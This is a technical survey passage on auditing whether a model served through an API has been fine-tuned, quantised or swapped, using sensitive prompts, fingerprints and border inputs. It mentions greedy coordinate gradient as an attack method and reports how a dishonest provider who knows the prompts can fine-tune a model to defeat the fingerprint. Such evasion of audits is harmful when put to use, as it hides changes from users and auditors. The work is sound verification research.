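All these candidates begin as guesses, which the auditor can check only by sending them to the model. If the auditor has the reference version's weights, they can instead calculate how much a prompt's answer would change if the weights changed, and then edit the prompt to make that change larger.

The idea comes from work on image classifiers, which assign a label such as "cat" to a picture. He et al. (2019) introduced *sensitive-sample fingerprinting*, which *RESF* (Hu, Bai et al., 2025) credits as the first method of its kind for detecting tampering through a black-box interface. The model's owner makes images whose labels are highly sensitive to small changes in the weights, and records the labels. Since a classifier always gives the same label to the same image, a different label later shows that someone has altered the model. Some later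 methods use images close to a decision boundary, where a slight change in the model flips the label. According to *SDBF*, a more recent method for such classifiers, this works clearly better than looking for steep gradients alone.

Language models break the assumption behind these methods, because an unchanged model can give different answers. Bai, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *ESF*, adapted the approach to them. They define the sensitivity of a prompt $x$ as

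$$S(x) = \left\lVert \frac{\partial f(W,x)}{\partial W} \right\rVert_F$$

where $f$ is the model's output and $W$ its weights. This is the square root of the sum of the squared derivatives, so it is large when small changes to the weights move the output a lot.

Maximising $S(x)$ directly takes too much computation for a large model, so Bai and colleagues simplify the problem in two ways. They argue that raising the sensitivity of one layer also raises that of the others, so the search can focus on the last layer. They then show that the last layer's sensitivity grows with the length of $e$, the vector it receives from the layer before. The last layer computes each token's score by multiplying $e$ by that token's weights, $z_i = w_i \cdot e$. If tampering changes these weights by $\delta$, the score changes by $\delta \cdot e$, which is typically larger in magnitude when $e$ is longer. The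 search therefore adjusts the prompt in small steps that lengthen $e$. The proofs rest on assumptions that real models satisfy only approximately, but when the researchers ran the search on a small Qwen model, the quantities rose together as predicted.

Length alone does not make a prompt discriminating, however, because a small shift in the scores may have little effect on the answers when one token is a clear favourite, as in the two-token example. Bai and colleagues prove that the expected change in the answers is at least a constant times $S(x)$, but the constant depends on how the scores turn into probabilities. It shrinks towards zero as one token's probability approaches 1, so the bound is weak for prompts with a clear favourite.

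To handle randomness, ESF records every token that the reference version could plausibly produce at certain positions in the answer. If the suspect version produces a token outside this list, the auditor reports a change. If the list is complete, such a token is strong evidence of a change, for the same reason that stray Thai words in Claude's English replies were strong evidence. If the list is incomplete, the chance of a false alarm grows with each prompt. Suppose each of five prompts has one such position, and the list leaves out tokens with a combined probability of 1%. An unchanged model will then fail the test 4.9% of the time.

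ESF also chooses prompts whose vectors $e$ lie far apart. Two prompts with nearly the same $e$ respond to the same changes in the last layer, so the second detects little that the first misses. With five prompts, Bai and colleagues detected at least 99.2% of the tampered models in tests that covered fine-tuning, compression and hidden backdoors. A single prompt can be much less sensitive than this, because if each of the five caught 62% of changes independently, together they would catch 99.2%.

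RESF, by many of the same researchers, tackles the problem of certainty more directly. It measures how undecided the model is by the entropy of the next token, $H(x) = -\sum_y p(y)\ln p(y)$, which is zero if one token is certain. The search then maximises

$$J(x) = \lVert \nabla_\theta H(x) \rVert - \lambda H(x)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the weights and $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms. The first term favours prompts whose entropy would change sharply if the weights changed. It serves as a stand-in for the unknown KL divergence. The second favours prompts that the unchanged model answers consistently, to keep false alarms down.

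This target differs from a border input. With only two possible tokens, entropy peaks when they tie, so a small shift in either direction barely changes it and the first term is zero. If the score gap responds equally strongly to the weights at every prompt, the first term is largest when the likelier token has a probability of about 82%. The second term pushes the search towards prompts where that probability is even higher. RESF may therefore miss prompts that produce exact ties, which are the most sensitive at low temperatures.

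One of RESF's theoretical guarantees is also too optimistic. It bounds the probability that an unchanged model departs from its most likely answer by $H/\ln|V|$, where $H$ is the entropy and $|V|$ is the vocabulary size. If a model answers "yes" 70% of the time and "no" otherwise, $H$ is 0.61. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the bound would be 5%, but the model answers "no" 30% of the time. A correct bound is $1-e^{-H}$, which is 46% in this case. Low entropy still reduces false alarms, but by less than the paper claims.

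The test does not depend on that bound. It checks whether tokens from outside the recorded list turn up too early, and whether the frequencies of the others fit any temperature the provider might have chosen. Suppose the reference version answers "Yes" 60% of the time, "Sure" 30% and "No" 10%. Halving the temperature would change this to about 78%, 20% and 2%. No temperature could make "No" more common than "Sure", so if that happens in a large enough sample, something else has changed. Hu, Bai and colleagues report detection accuracy of up to 98.8% with five prompts, even for very light fine-tuning. The test uses more than five queries, because it may repeat each prompt until it reaches a verdict or its query limit.

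### One optimisation loop, step by step

Other researchers optimise prompts to recognise a model rather than to detect tampering. TRAP (Gubri et al., 2024) searches for a *suffix*, a string of tokens added to the end of a prompt, that makes the reference version give a chosen answer. If the suspect version gives the same answer, it is probably the same model.

LLMPrint, which Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Fingerprinting LLMs via Prompt Injection*, present, asks for less. Each prompt only has to make the reference version slightly prefer one word to another as the first token of its answer. The researchers build the prompts with greedy coordinate gradient, a search method that also serves for attacks on language models:

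1. Choose two words of the same kind, such as "cat" and "dog", that are each a single token.
2. Write the fixed instruction "Randomly output a word from your vocabulary", followed by a suffix of 20 placeholder tokens.
3. Run the reference version on this prompt and read the scores it gives to every possible first token. Combine them into a *loss*, a number that is lower the closer the prompt is to its goal.
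4. Use the weights to compute the gradient of the loss at each position in the suffix. This gives a rough estimate of which replacement tokens would lower it.
5. Try a batch of these replacements, each changing one token, and keep the best.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for 1,000 rounds, then start again with another pair of words.

The loss has two parts. If $z^+$ is the score of the word that should win and $z^-$ the score of the other, the first part is

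$$-\ln \sigma(z^+ - z^-) + \alpha\,|z^+ - z^-|, \qquad \sigma(m) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-m}}$$

The logarithm rewards a lead for the first word, while the other term penalises a large gap in either direction. At the default setting, $\alpha = 0.5$, the two terms balance exactly when the scores are equal. The loss is then 0.69, compared with 0.81 when the first word leads by 1 and 1.81 when the second word does. LLMPrint thus constructs border inputs, while Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues have to search for them.

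The second part of the loss keeps other words out of the contest:

$$\max\Big(0,\; \ln \sum_{k} e^{z_k} - z^+\Big)$$

The sum covers every token except the two chosen words. This part is zero when the first word is at least as likely as those tokens combined. If the two words are then equally likely, each has a probability of at least one third.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues made 300 such prompts for each model. To test a suspect model through a black-box interface, they sent each prompt 100 times, for a total of 30,000 queries, and noted which of the two words came up more often. They counted how many of the 300 preferences matched the reference version's and compared that count with the counts for 13 unrelated models.

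The main experiment covered five reference models, with 463 variants that had undergone further training and 230 that were quantised. LLMPrint recognised between 87% and 96% of the further-trained variants, depending on the reference model, and between 81% and 98% of the quantised ones. It wrongly matched at most 1.5% of unrelated models. The researchers also ran several other methods on Llama 3 8B:

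| Method | Further-trained variants recognised | Unrelated further-trained models wrongly matched | Quantised variants recognised | Unrelated quantised models wrongly matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRAP | 60% | 50% | 79% | 59% |
| LLMmap | 79% | 8% | 33% | 56% |
| LLMPrint with a hand-written prompt | 1% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| LLMPrint | 94% | 0% | 83% | 0% |

The third row is the clearest evidence that the optimisation matters. When the researchers replaced the computed suffix with a plain request to choose between the two words and slightly prefer the first, leaving the rest of the test unchanged, they recognised almost nothing. The results for TRAP and LLMmap need more caution, because they come from the designers of a competing method. They also measure something other than LLMmap's purpose, which is to tell versions apart.

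A fine-tuned or quantised copy of the reference model passes LLMPrint's test. This helps a developer who wants to show that someone has copied a model, but not a customer who suspects a reseller of quantising one to save money. On average, these variants disagreed with the reference model's preferences on 40% of the prompts, but LLMPrint still recognises them because unrelated models disagreed on 86%.

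An auditor looking for changes could instead treat lost preferences in the same answers as evidence of a change. The auditor would need to set a new threshold by repeatedly testing the unchanged reference version, because chance alone can reverse which of two nearly tied words comes up more often in 100 answers.

### What the sharper prompts cost

Computing LLMPrint's 300 prompts for Llama 3 8B took about 60 hours on one graphics card, which is manageable, and the developer has to do it only once. The greater obstacle is that computing them requires the model's weights. For a closed model, only the developer can do this, so Bai and colleagues propose that the developer give the prompts to a trusted third party, which then supplies them to customers. The prompts can reveal whether a cloud company has altered the developer's model, but they don't help a customer who distrusts the developer.

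*Reading Between the Lines* (2025) estimates gradients without access to the weights by swapping words in the prompt for others of similar meaning and observing how the model's output changes. These gradients describe how the output responds to changes in the prompt, but ESF and RESF require gradients with respect to the weights. The paper uses its estimates as a fingerprint for protecting copyright, not to find sensitive prompts.

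Computed suffixes can also look like gibberish. Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested whether a provider could filter out their prompts by *perplexity*, a measure of how improbable a text looks to a language model. A filter set to block only one in 1,000 ordinary exam questions blocked 19% of their prompts, and a prompt-injection detector blocked 5%. With either filter, the remaining prompts were still enough to recognise at least 92% of the further-trained variants of Llama 3 8B. Losing one or two prompts could matter more for a method that uses only five. Repetition may expose LLMPrint more than strange wording does, since few ordinary users send the same 300 prompts 100 times each.

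Sensitive prompts also need to be kept secret. When the researchers played a dishonest provider who knew the exact prompts and word pairs, they fine-tuned the suspect models to reverse the preferences, and LLMPrint recognised none of them. When they knew the fixed instruction and the search settings but not the word pairs, they built 300 prompts to train against, and recognition still dropped to 17%. When they had only a general knowledge of the method, recognition stayed at 97%. A developer who publishes sensitive prompts therefore risks making them useless. Everyday instructions avoid this problem because the auditor can draw a new set for each audit.

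A prompt that produces a near-tie on the auditor's computer may not produce one on the provider's, even without an adversary. A system prompt or different arithmetic rounding could break the tie, and border inputs transfer only partly between providers of the same model. An auditor with access to an endpoint known to serve the claimed model should therefore test the computed prompts there before relying on them.

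## Eliminating weak prompts while querying both versions

An auditor who can query both versions can try prompts on both and keep the ones whose outputs differ. But images made from one prompt vary so much that judging the prompt takes dozens of them, and an auditor who makes the same number of images with all 50 prompts in a library will use most of the queries on prompts that turn out to be useless. It is more efficient to make a few images with each prompt, drop the prompts that are clearly worse at telling the versions apart, and use the remaining queries on the rest.

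*PromptLA* (Zhang, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) presents an early method that uses this approach for text-to-image models. The method is meant for a publisher who has licensed a model for use without changes and suspects that a customer has fine-tuned it, perhaps to make fake pictures of celebrities. The publisher can run the original model but sees only the images the customer's service returns.

### How PromptLA searches its library

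The library holds 50 prompts written by GPT-4, some of them as short as "Lion" or "abstract". The search works through it in small groups:

1. Pick five untested prompts at random.
2. In each round, have both versions make five new images from every prompt still in the group.
3. Score each prompt by how far the suspect version's images lie from the reference version's, and average its scores from all rounds so far. The prompt with the highest average is the leader.
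4. From round 5 onwards, run a statistical test comparing each of the other prompts with the leader, and drop those that are significantly worse.
5. Stop when one prompt remains or round 10 ends. If the leader's average score reaches a fixed threshold, report a change.
6. Otherwise, return to step 1 with five new prompts. If no leader in the whole library reaches the threshold, report no change.

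The "LA" stands for learning automaton, a program that learns which of several actions works best by trying them repeatedly in an environment that responds at random. Zhang and colleagues took their elimination rule from *A Novel Framework for Learning Automata* (Di, Li and colleagues, 2019), but changed the rule's goal because an auditor needs only a good enough prompt, not the best one in the library.

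PromptLA reuses earlier images to get more scores from few images. In round $r$, it computes $r$ new scores for each prompt, the first from sets of 5 images, the next from sets of 10, and so on up to $5r$. A prompt has 15 scores after round 5 and 55 after round 10. The elimination rule uses Student's t-test for up to 30 scores, which covers rounds 5 to 7, and a Z-test after that.

Both tests assume that the scores are independent, but after ten rounds, all 55 scores come from the same ten batches of images. If they carry only as much information as ten independent scores, the test underestimates the uncertainty in the average by a factor of about 2.3. PromptLA will then drop prompts on weaker evidence than its significance level implies.

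### Why the score is a ratio

PromptLA uses Inception-v3, an image classifier, to compute an embedding of each image. For each prompt, it fits a multivariate normal distribution $P$ to the embeddings of the reference version's images and another, $Q$, to those of the suspect version's. It also fits a third, $P'$, to a second, independent set of images from the reference version. The score is the *relative KL divergence*:

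$$\beta = \frac{\text{KL}(P,Q)}{\text{KL}(P,P')} - 1$$

The numerator alone would be misleading because two sets of images from the same version never have exactly the same average embedding or spread. Their estimated KL divergence is therefore above zero even though the true value is zero, and the size of this error depends on the prompt.

A prompt can produce a larger divergence between the two versions and still distinguish them less well, because much of the divergence may be the reference version's own variation. Suppose the estimated divergence between the versions is 12 on one prompt and 3 on another, and two sets of images from the reference version are 10 apart on the first prompt and 2 apart on the second. The first prompt scores 0.2 and the second scores 0.5. A score near zero means that the suspect version's images are about as far from the reference version's as two sets of reference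 images are from each other. A threshold of 0.25 requires the suspect version's images to be at least 25% further away than that.

A simplified case shows what the division does. Suppose an embedding has $d$ independent entries, and the auditor already knows how much each one varies and only has to estimate their averages from $m$ images per set. Two sets from the same version will have an estimated divergence of about $d/m$. If the versions differ by a true divergence of $D$, the estimate will be about $D + d/m$. The score is then roughly

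$$\beta \approx \frac{D + d/m}{d/m} - 1 = \frac{mD}{d}$$

When every prompt has the same number of images, this score ranks prompts by their true divergence. But the score also grows with the number of images, so the divergence needed to reach a threshold of 0.25 depends on how many are used. PromptLA averages scores from sets of different sizes, and in this simplified case the same prompt would score about 1.7 times as high after ten rounds as after five. An auditor who changes the number of images or rounds therefore needs a new threshold.

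### How well it worked

Zhang and colleagues tested PromptLA on four open models: Stable Diffusion 1.5, SDXL, HunyuanDiT 1.2 and FLUX.1-dev. They made 13 comparisons with altered versions, which included full fine-tunes, LoRA fine-tunes (which train a small set of added weights), copies with random noise in the weights, and rollbacks to an older release. The mean AUC was 0.969 with a significance level of 0.01 for dropping prompts and a threshold of 0.25 for reporting a change, and 0.972 when these were set to 0.05 and 0.3.

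For comparison, the researchers adapted five methods for working out which model made an image. They trained each as a classifier to separate the original model from one altered version, then tested it on all the altered versions. The best had a mean AUC of 0.722. These classifiers were usually perfect or nearly perfect on the change they had trained on, but some had an AUC of zero on other changes, meaning they ranked the altered model's images as less suspicious than the original's. This is good evidence that a classifier trained on one change may miss another, but weaker evidence about PromptLA's choice of prompts.

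A comparison with random choice is more informative. The researchers tested prompts from the same library in random order, making 50 images with each and using the same thresholds. When the suspect version was unchanged Stable Diffusion 1.5, random choice gave a false alarm 58% of the time at the lower threshold, compared with 10% for PromptLA. At the higher threshold, the figures were 35% and 25%. The table gives the other results for the first setting, including the average number of images per audit.

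| Suspect version of Stable Diffusion 1.5 | AUC, random choice | AUC, PromptLA | Images, random choice | Images, PromptLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | – | – | 1,890 | 1,645 |
| LoRA fine-tune, easy to detect | 0.952 | 0.995 | 52 | 134 |
| LoRA fine-tune, harder to detect | 0.756 | 0.945 | 293 | 551 |
| Slight noise in the weights | 0.572 | 0.732 | 1,159 | 1,354 |
| Rollback to version 1.4 | 0.629 | 0.928 | 1,078 | 846 |

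PromptLA used 22% fewer images than random choice to detect the rollback but more than twice as many to detect the easy fine-tune. It cannot drop any prompt before round 5, by which time five prompts have used 125 images, whereas random choice can report a change after 50. Searching for a good prompt therefore helps little when almost any prompt would reveal the change. In the second setting, PromptLA cut the number of images needed to detect the rollback by about half, from 1,695 to 859. It also saved images on the slight noise but again needed more for both LoRA fine-tunes.

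Random choice also appears to need fewer images than it does, because a false alarm ends the search early. The reported image counts seem to include only the suspect version's images, since 52 is barely more than random choice needs for one prompt. The auditor must also generate at least as many images with the reference version, though a publisher can do that privately.

Auditing an unchanged model takes the most images, because PromptLA has to go through the whole library before clearing the model. Larger changes take far fewer images to find. Tripling the noise in the weights raised the AUC from 0.732 to 0.993 and cut the number of images used from 1,354 to 148.

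PromptLA's lower false-alarm rate may be due as much to averaging as to its choice of prompts, because the experiment changed both at once. With random choice, each prompt was judged by a single score, while PromptLA averaged up to 55 scores, and an average is less likely to cross the threshold by chance.

The evidence is also thin. The researchers say they ran each test 20 times, so a false-alarm rate of 10% means two false alarms, and the true rate could plausibly be between 1% and 32%. At the higher threshold, the difference between 35% and 25% would be two runs in 20. The 58% figure cannot come from 20 runs, so that case presumably had more. They also picked the two settings because these had done well in testing, which probably makes the results somewhat better than an auditor would get on a new model.

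The second setting gave more false alarms than the first despite its higher threshold. Its looser significance level lets PromptLA drop prompts sooner, so the surviving prompt's score comes from fewer images and is more likely to be high by chance.

### Finding the best prompt as a bandit problem

Statisticians have studied this kind of search since the 1950s as the *multi-armed bandit problem*, named after slot machines. Each machine, or arm, pays out at random with an unknown average, and the player decides which to try next. In *best-arm identification*, the player wants to find the arm with the highest average payout in as few tries as possible, regardless of winnings along the way. For an auditor, each prompt is an arm and its score is the payout.

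Even-Dar, Mannor and Mansour (2006), in *Action Elimination and Stopping Conditions for the Multi-Armed Bandit and Reinforcement Learning*, analyse *successive elimination*, which closely resembles PromptLA. The algorithm tries every remaining arm once per round. If payouts lie between 0 and 1, it assumes after $t$ rounds that each average is within

$$r_t = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(c\,n\,t^2/\delta)}{t}}$$

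of the truth, where $n$ is the number of arms, $\delta$ is the acceptable probability of error and $c$ is a constant greater than 4. It drops any arm that trails the leader by $2r_t$ or more. With probability at least $1-\delta$, it never drops the best arm, and the number of tries is at most on the order of

$$\sum_{i=2}^{n} \frac{\ln\!\big(n/(\delta\Delta_i)\big)}{\Delta_i^2}$$

Here $\Delta_i$ is the gap between the average reward of the best arm and that of arm $i$. Because the gap is squared, a prompt with half the gap takes about four times as many tries to eliminate.

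The formula helps explain PromptLA's uneven savings. Suppose the best of 50 prompts is ahead of one other by 0.1 and ahead of the remaining 48 by 0.5. Ignoring the constants and logarithms, the auditor needs 100 units of effort for each of the top two prompts and only 4 for each of the rest, or 392 in total. An auditor who gives every prompt the same number of queries needs 100 units for each, or 5,000. But if all the other prompts are 0.1 behind, elimination also takes 5,000. Elimination saves effort only when many prompts are clearly worse than the best one. If the versions are identical, every gap is zero and the algorithm may never finish, which is why PromptLA needs its limit of ten rounds.

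An auditor who will accept a prompt within $\varepsilon$ of the best can instead use median elimination, which Even-Dar and colleagues also present. It takes on the order of $(n/\varepsilon^2)\ln(1/\delta)$ tries, however small the gaps are. In the worst case, no algorithm can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

These guarantees require many trials. With 50 prompts, a 5% chance of error and $c=5$, successive elimination would typically need about 11,000 trials to drop a prompt that is 0.1 behind the best, which is impractically many images to generate to reject one prompt. PromptLA keeps the number practical by giving up the guarantee. The margin $2r_t$ accounts for every arm and every round, whereas PromptLA runs up to 24 tests in each group of five prompts without correcting for the number of tests. It is therefore more likely to drop the best prompt by mistake, although this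 does little harm if another good one remains.

### How choosing a prompt causes false alarms

Choosing the prompt with the highest score creates a more serious problem, because a score can be high by luck. Suppose an auditor tests 50 prompts, each with a 5% false-alarm rate, and reports a change if any of them shows one. If the tests are independent, the probability of at least one false alarm is

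$$1 - 0.95^{50} = 92\%$$

An auditor who reports only the best prompt has the same problem. If the versions are identical and the 50 scores scatter around zero with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest score will average about 0.22. Anyone who did not know about the other 49 prompts would think that this one could tell the versions apart.

This may be what happened with random choice in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. A false-alarm rate of 1.7% per prompt would be enough to produce a rate of 58% over the whole library. PromptLA's rates of 10% and 25% already include this effect, because they come from running the entire search on an unchanged model. But those rates are too high for a publisher who wants to accuse a customer of breaking a licence.

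### Testing on fresh answers

The simplest remedy is to choose the prompt using one set of answers and test it on a new set. If the versions are identical, chance differences that favored the prompt in the first set do not carry over to the second, so a test at the 5% level still gives false alarms 5% of the time.

Jitkrittum, Szabó and colleagues (2016), in *Interpretable Distribution Features with Maximum Testing Power*, show how much an auditor might gain from this. They compare two collections of data by picking a *test location*, a point in the space of possible data, and checking whether the items in one collection are on average more similar to it than the items in the other. A test location plays much the same role as a prompt, since many locations show no difference between the collections and a few show a large one. To find a good location, they maximise

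$$\lambda = n\,\mu^{\top}\Sigma^{-1}\mu$$

where $n$ is the number of items in each collection, $\mu$ is the expected difference in similarity and $\Sigma$ is its covariance. For a single location, this is $n$ times the squared difference divided by its variance. Like PromptLA's score, it favours a difference that is large compared with ordinary variation.

In one experiment, the researchers tried to distinguish machine-learning papers on Bayesian inference from papers on deep learning by the words in them. They chose the location using half the papers and ran the test on the other half, with an intended false-alarm rate of 1%. The power was 95.4%, compared with 3.4% for a location chosen at random. When both collections contained only papers on Bayesian inference, the test with the chosen location gave a false alarm in 1.2% of 500 trials.

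Choosing prompts takes more data than choosing test locations, because the same papers can be used to assess every location, while an image made from one prompt reveals little about how well another prompt would work. *Informative Features for Model Comparison* (Jitkrittum, Sangkloy and colleagues, 2018), a follow-up that compares image generators, set aside only 20% of the data for choosing locations. With prompts, choosing will probably take most of the data. PromptLA used an average of 846 images to detect the rollback, so 50 fresh images from the winning prompt would add only 6% to that number.

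The auditor also has to account for the number of fresh tests. PromptLA can produce ten leaders from a library of 50 prompts, and testing each at 5% would again inflate the total false-alarm rate, though by less than testing all 50 would. The auditor can either test each leader at 0.5%, which keeps the total rate to at most 5%, or finish the search and test only the best of the ten.

The follow-up also warns that one model may fit the data better at one location and worse at another, and that a chosen location indicates how the models differ only if the final test finds a difference. Similarly, if a prompt wins the search but fails on fresh images, the auditor should not treat its subject as a clue to what has changed.

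### Correcting the threshold instead

An auditor who wants to use the same answers for both purposes can make the threshold stricter. Testing each of the 50 prompts at 0.1% keeps the total false-alarm rate at or below 5%, even if the tests are not independent. But each prompt then needs about 2.2 times as many answers as at 5% to reach the same 90% power.

Testing the selected prompt on fresh answers does not always greatly reduce the total number of answers needed. Suppose only one of the 50 prompts is useful, and 100 answers to it would give 90% power at the 5% level. Testing every prompt at the stricter threshold takes about 223 answers per prompt, or 11,200 in total. If the auditor instead selects the top-ranked prompt first, using equal numbers of answers and no elimination, it takes about 155 answers per prompt to have a 90% chance of selecting the useful one. The fresh test brings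 the total to about 7,900, with a lower overall power of about 81%. Most of these answers are used to find the useful prompt, and elimination can reduce that number.

The auditor can also calibrate the whole search at once by running it many times with the reference version in both roles, then setting the threshold so that only 5% of the final scores exceed it. This accounts for the choice of prompts, the overlapping scores and anything else that raises the final scores. However, 100 searches would take more than nine days at about 1,645 images per search and five seconds per image, the speed Zhang and colleagues report for Stable Diffusion 1.5.

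*Post Selection Inference with Incomplete Maximum Mean Discrepancy Estimator* (2018) describes a more exact correction, which measures how unlikely a winner's score is given that it won. Suppose the scores are normally distributed and measured in standard deviations, and the runner-up scored 1.5. The winner must then have scored more than 1.5, whether or not anything has changed. Only 5% of scores above 1.5 are also above 2.71, so the threshold rises from the usual 1.645 to 2.71.

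This avoids setting any answers aside, but the auditor must know exactly how the choice depended on the data. *More Powerful Selective Kernel Tests for Feature Selection* (2019), which improves on the power of the 2018 test, acknowledges that this can be hard to determine. It would be particularly hard for PromptLA, which drops prompts over several rounds using overlapping scores, so testing on fresh images is simpler.

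### What has followed PromptLA

Later work on text-to-image models has mostly replaced PromptLA's search rather than refined it. For example, *Verify Claimed Text-to-Image Models via Boundary-Aware Prompt Optimization* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the reference version's weights to compute prompts for which that version sometimes generates one subject and sometimes another, while other models do not. The user then needs only ten images from the suspect service.

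Zhao and colleagues report an average accuracy of 0.96 over five models, compared with 0.60 for TVN, an earlier version of *VerifyPrompt* (2024), which searches for prompts that make only the claimed model produce a particular image. *VerifyPrompt* reports over 90% accuracy on four models. Zhao and colleagues' figures seem to rest on only five or six comparisons per model, and they concern substituting a different model, not a light fine-tune of the same one.

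Other recent methods fingerprint models rather than detect changes. To recognise fine-tuned copies of a model, Lee, Koo and Kwak (2026), in *CSF*, use prompts with unusual combinations, such as "a dangerous urban nocturnal animal", because fine-tuning data will rarely include them and so will barely change which animal the model draws. Their test takes 1,260 images, which cost about $50 at $0.04 each. At that price, clearing an unchanged model with PromptLA would cost about $66. *Fingerprinting Text-to-Image Diffusion Models via Collapsed Generation* (2026) also optimises prompts to recognise a model after pruning, quantisation or fine-tuning.

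The most direct successor, *FARE* (Yao and Juarez, 2026), trains a detector instead of choosing prompts. It assumes that a provider has had an image model certified and may later switch to a cheaper one. Before deployment, the auditor trains the detector on 100,000 images from the certified version. The detector divides each image into patches, filters out most of the subject matter to leave faint traces of how the model made the picture, and scores the image by its most suspicious patches. The auditor then uses 10,000 other images to set the threshold so that the detector rejects about 1% of genuine images. Keeping these images out of the training set serves the same purpose as testing a chosen prompt on fresh answers.

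After that, FARE can test a single image from the deployed service. Yao and Juarez report that it outperforms other detectors even when the provider switches to a similar version of the same model. For false-alarm rates below 1%, FARE works better with a small batch of images than with one. The 110,000 images would cost $4,400 at $0.04 each. The auditor buys them only once, whereas PromptLA starts a new search for every audit.

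The two methods also define a change differently. FARE treats any undeclared processing, including JPEG compression, as a violation, while PromptLA is meant to ignore such processing. PromptLA's AUC stayed high when Zhang and colleagues cropped or compressed the images.

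## Prompts on which the model is undecided between two answers

PromptLA compares two versions that the auditor can already query. An auditor who wants to detect a future update has only the reference version, and must choose prompts without knowing what will change. For language models, the low-temperature theorem suggests looking for border inputs, because even a slight change to the model is likely to break the tie between the possible first tokens. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues built *Black-Box Border Input Tracking* (B3IT) on this idea, using only the tokens the API returns.

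An audit with B3IT has three steps:

1. Send short random prompts at the lowest temperature the API accepts, usually zero, three times each. Keep the prompts that get more than one first token.
2. Send each chosen prompt another 50 times and record how often each first token appears.
3. At every later check, send each chosen prompt three times and compare the new first tokens with the recorded ones.

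The auditor does the first two steps only once. The researchers settled on five border inputs, so every later check takes 15 queries.

### Searching with random prompts

The prompts don't have to make sense, because a tie between two tokens can occur on nonsense as easily as on a sensible question. Providers charge by the token, so the researchers used the shortest prompts they could find, typically a single token. They took these prompts from the vocabularies of 11 tokenizers (the programs that split text into tokens), which cover 47 models. If a model's tokenizer was unknown, as with Claude, they started with the strings that most of the known tokenizers treat as one token.

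Border inputs are uncommon but easy to find. In a test of 20,000 short prompts on each of nine open models, between 105 and 1,182 prompts per model were border inputs, or 0.5% to 6%. At these rates, finding five takes about 250 to 2,900 queries.

The auditor has to decide how many times to try each prompt before giving up on it. Suppose a share $f$ of the prompts are border inputs, each with two equally likely first tokens, and all the others always get the same token. The auditor stops as soon as two answers differ, or after $m$ answers. A border input gives $m$ identical answers with probability $(1/2)^{m-1}$, so the auditor recognises it with probability $1-(1/2)^{m-1}$. An ordinary prompt always uses up all $m$ queries, while a border input uses $3-(1/2)^{m-2}$ on average. Dividing the average number of queries per prompt by the chance that the prompt yields a find gives the cost of each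 border input:

$$\mathcal{L}(m) = \frac{(1-f)\,m + f\left[3-(1/2)^{m-2}\right]}{f\left[1-(1/2)^{m-1}\right]}$$

| Answers per prompt | Share of border inputs found | Queries per find | Queries per find if $f$ = 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $4/f$ | 400 |
| 3 | 75% | $4/f - 0.67$ | 399 |
| 4 | 87.5% | $4.57/f - 1.43$ | 456 |

If the auditor compares answers as they arrive, requesting up to three per prompt always takes fewer queries per border input found than requesting two, but the saving is less than one query. Requesting up to four takes fewer queries than up to three only if more than 75% of the prompts are border inputs, far above the shares in these experiments. The saving from a third answer disappears if the auditor sends all three queries before comparing the answers, as in the researchers' pseudocode, because two and three answers then both take $4/f$ queries per find. The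 better reason to use three is that the auditor finds three-quarters of the border inputs instead of half, which helps if there are few short prompts left to try.

Many border inputs are only near-ties. If the model answers a prompt with one token 90% of the time and another 10%, three answers will include both tokens only 27% of the time, compared with 75% for an even split. The search therefore favours evenly split prompts, which are also the most sensitive.

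The search also avoids a problem with PromptLA, in which a prompt can be selected by luck and then cause a false alarm. The test does not reuse the three answers that led the auditor to keep a prompt. If the second token appears only once in a thousand answers, one token will almost certainly dominate the 50 fresh answers, and the auditor can treat the prompt as having one dominant answer.

### How a model comes to be exactly undecided

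Exact ties are possible partly because computers store numbers with limited precision. Many models run in bfloat16, a format that keeps only eight significant binary digits. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can store are 0.125 apart, so scores of 19.98 and 20.03 are both rounded to 20.

Sindiramutty (2026), in *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, measured how much rounding disturbs the scores in six families of models. Rounding disturbed the scores eight times as much in bfloat16 as in float16, which keeps three more binary digits, and 8,192 times as much in float16 as in the 32-bit format, which keeps another 13. Sindiramutty also trained models to widen the gap between their top two scores. Where the chosen token still flipped after this training, the median gap was 0.125, which is one bfloat16 step for scores between 16 and 32.

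Even when rounding makes two scores equal, a program that settles every tie by the same rule, such as taking the first of the equal scores, would give the same token every time at temperature zero. For the answers to vary, the scores also have to change slightly from one run to the next. A server usually processes several requests as a batch, and the batch size affects the order in which it adds numbers. Because the server rounds as it goes, the order affects the total. In bfloat16, for example, 256 plus 1 is 256, because the format cannot store 257. Adding 1 to 256 twice therefore gives 256, while adding 1 to 1 first and then adding 256 gives 258.

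*Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) gives an example of batch size changing a model's answer at temperature zero. Qwen3-8B received one prompt alone, in batches of 8, 32 and 128 copies, and among 128 mixed requests. Only the batch of eight changed the answer, starting at the 58th token. In a larger test with 12 combinations of hardware and batch size, *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that answers could diverge when rounding swapped the two most likely tokens, and that 32-bit arithmetic almost eliminated the variation. A border input is a prompt for which such a swap can happen at the first token.

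How common border inputs are therefore depends on the provider's equipment as well as the model. About 1,000 requests to DeepInfra's copy of DeepSeek-V3.2 turned up over 100 border inputs, while 6,000 requests to DeepSeek's own endpoint turned up none. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found about 50 on Anthropic's API, but none on Amazon Bedrock in nearly 15,000 requests.

If a provider eliminated the variation between runs, as Thinking Machines has proposed, an auditor would find no border inputs at temperature zero. A slightly higher temperature would bring back some randomness. Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues found more border inputs at higher temperatures, but warn that these are less selective.

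### Comparing the sets of tokens

Near temperature zero, a model with $k$ tokens tied for most likely should give each of them with probability $1/k$ and never give any other. The set of tokens that can appear is the distribution's *support*. In B3IT's basic test, the auditor compares the supports and reports a change if any token appears in the reference answers but not the new ones, or vice versa.

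This test gives a false alarm when nothing has changed but one sample happens to lack a token. A given token is missing from $n$ answers with probability $(1-1/k)^n$, and any of the $k$ tokens could be the missing one. With $n_1$ reference answers and $n_2$ new ones, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most

$$k\left(q^{n_1} + q^{n_2}\right), \qquad q = 1-\frac{1}{k}$$

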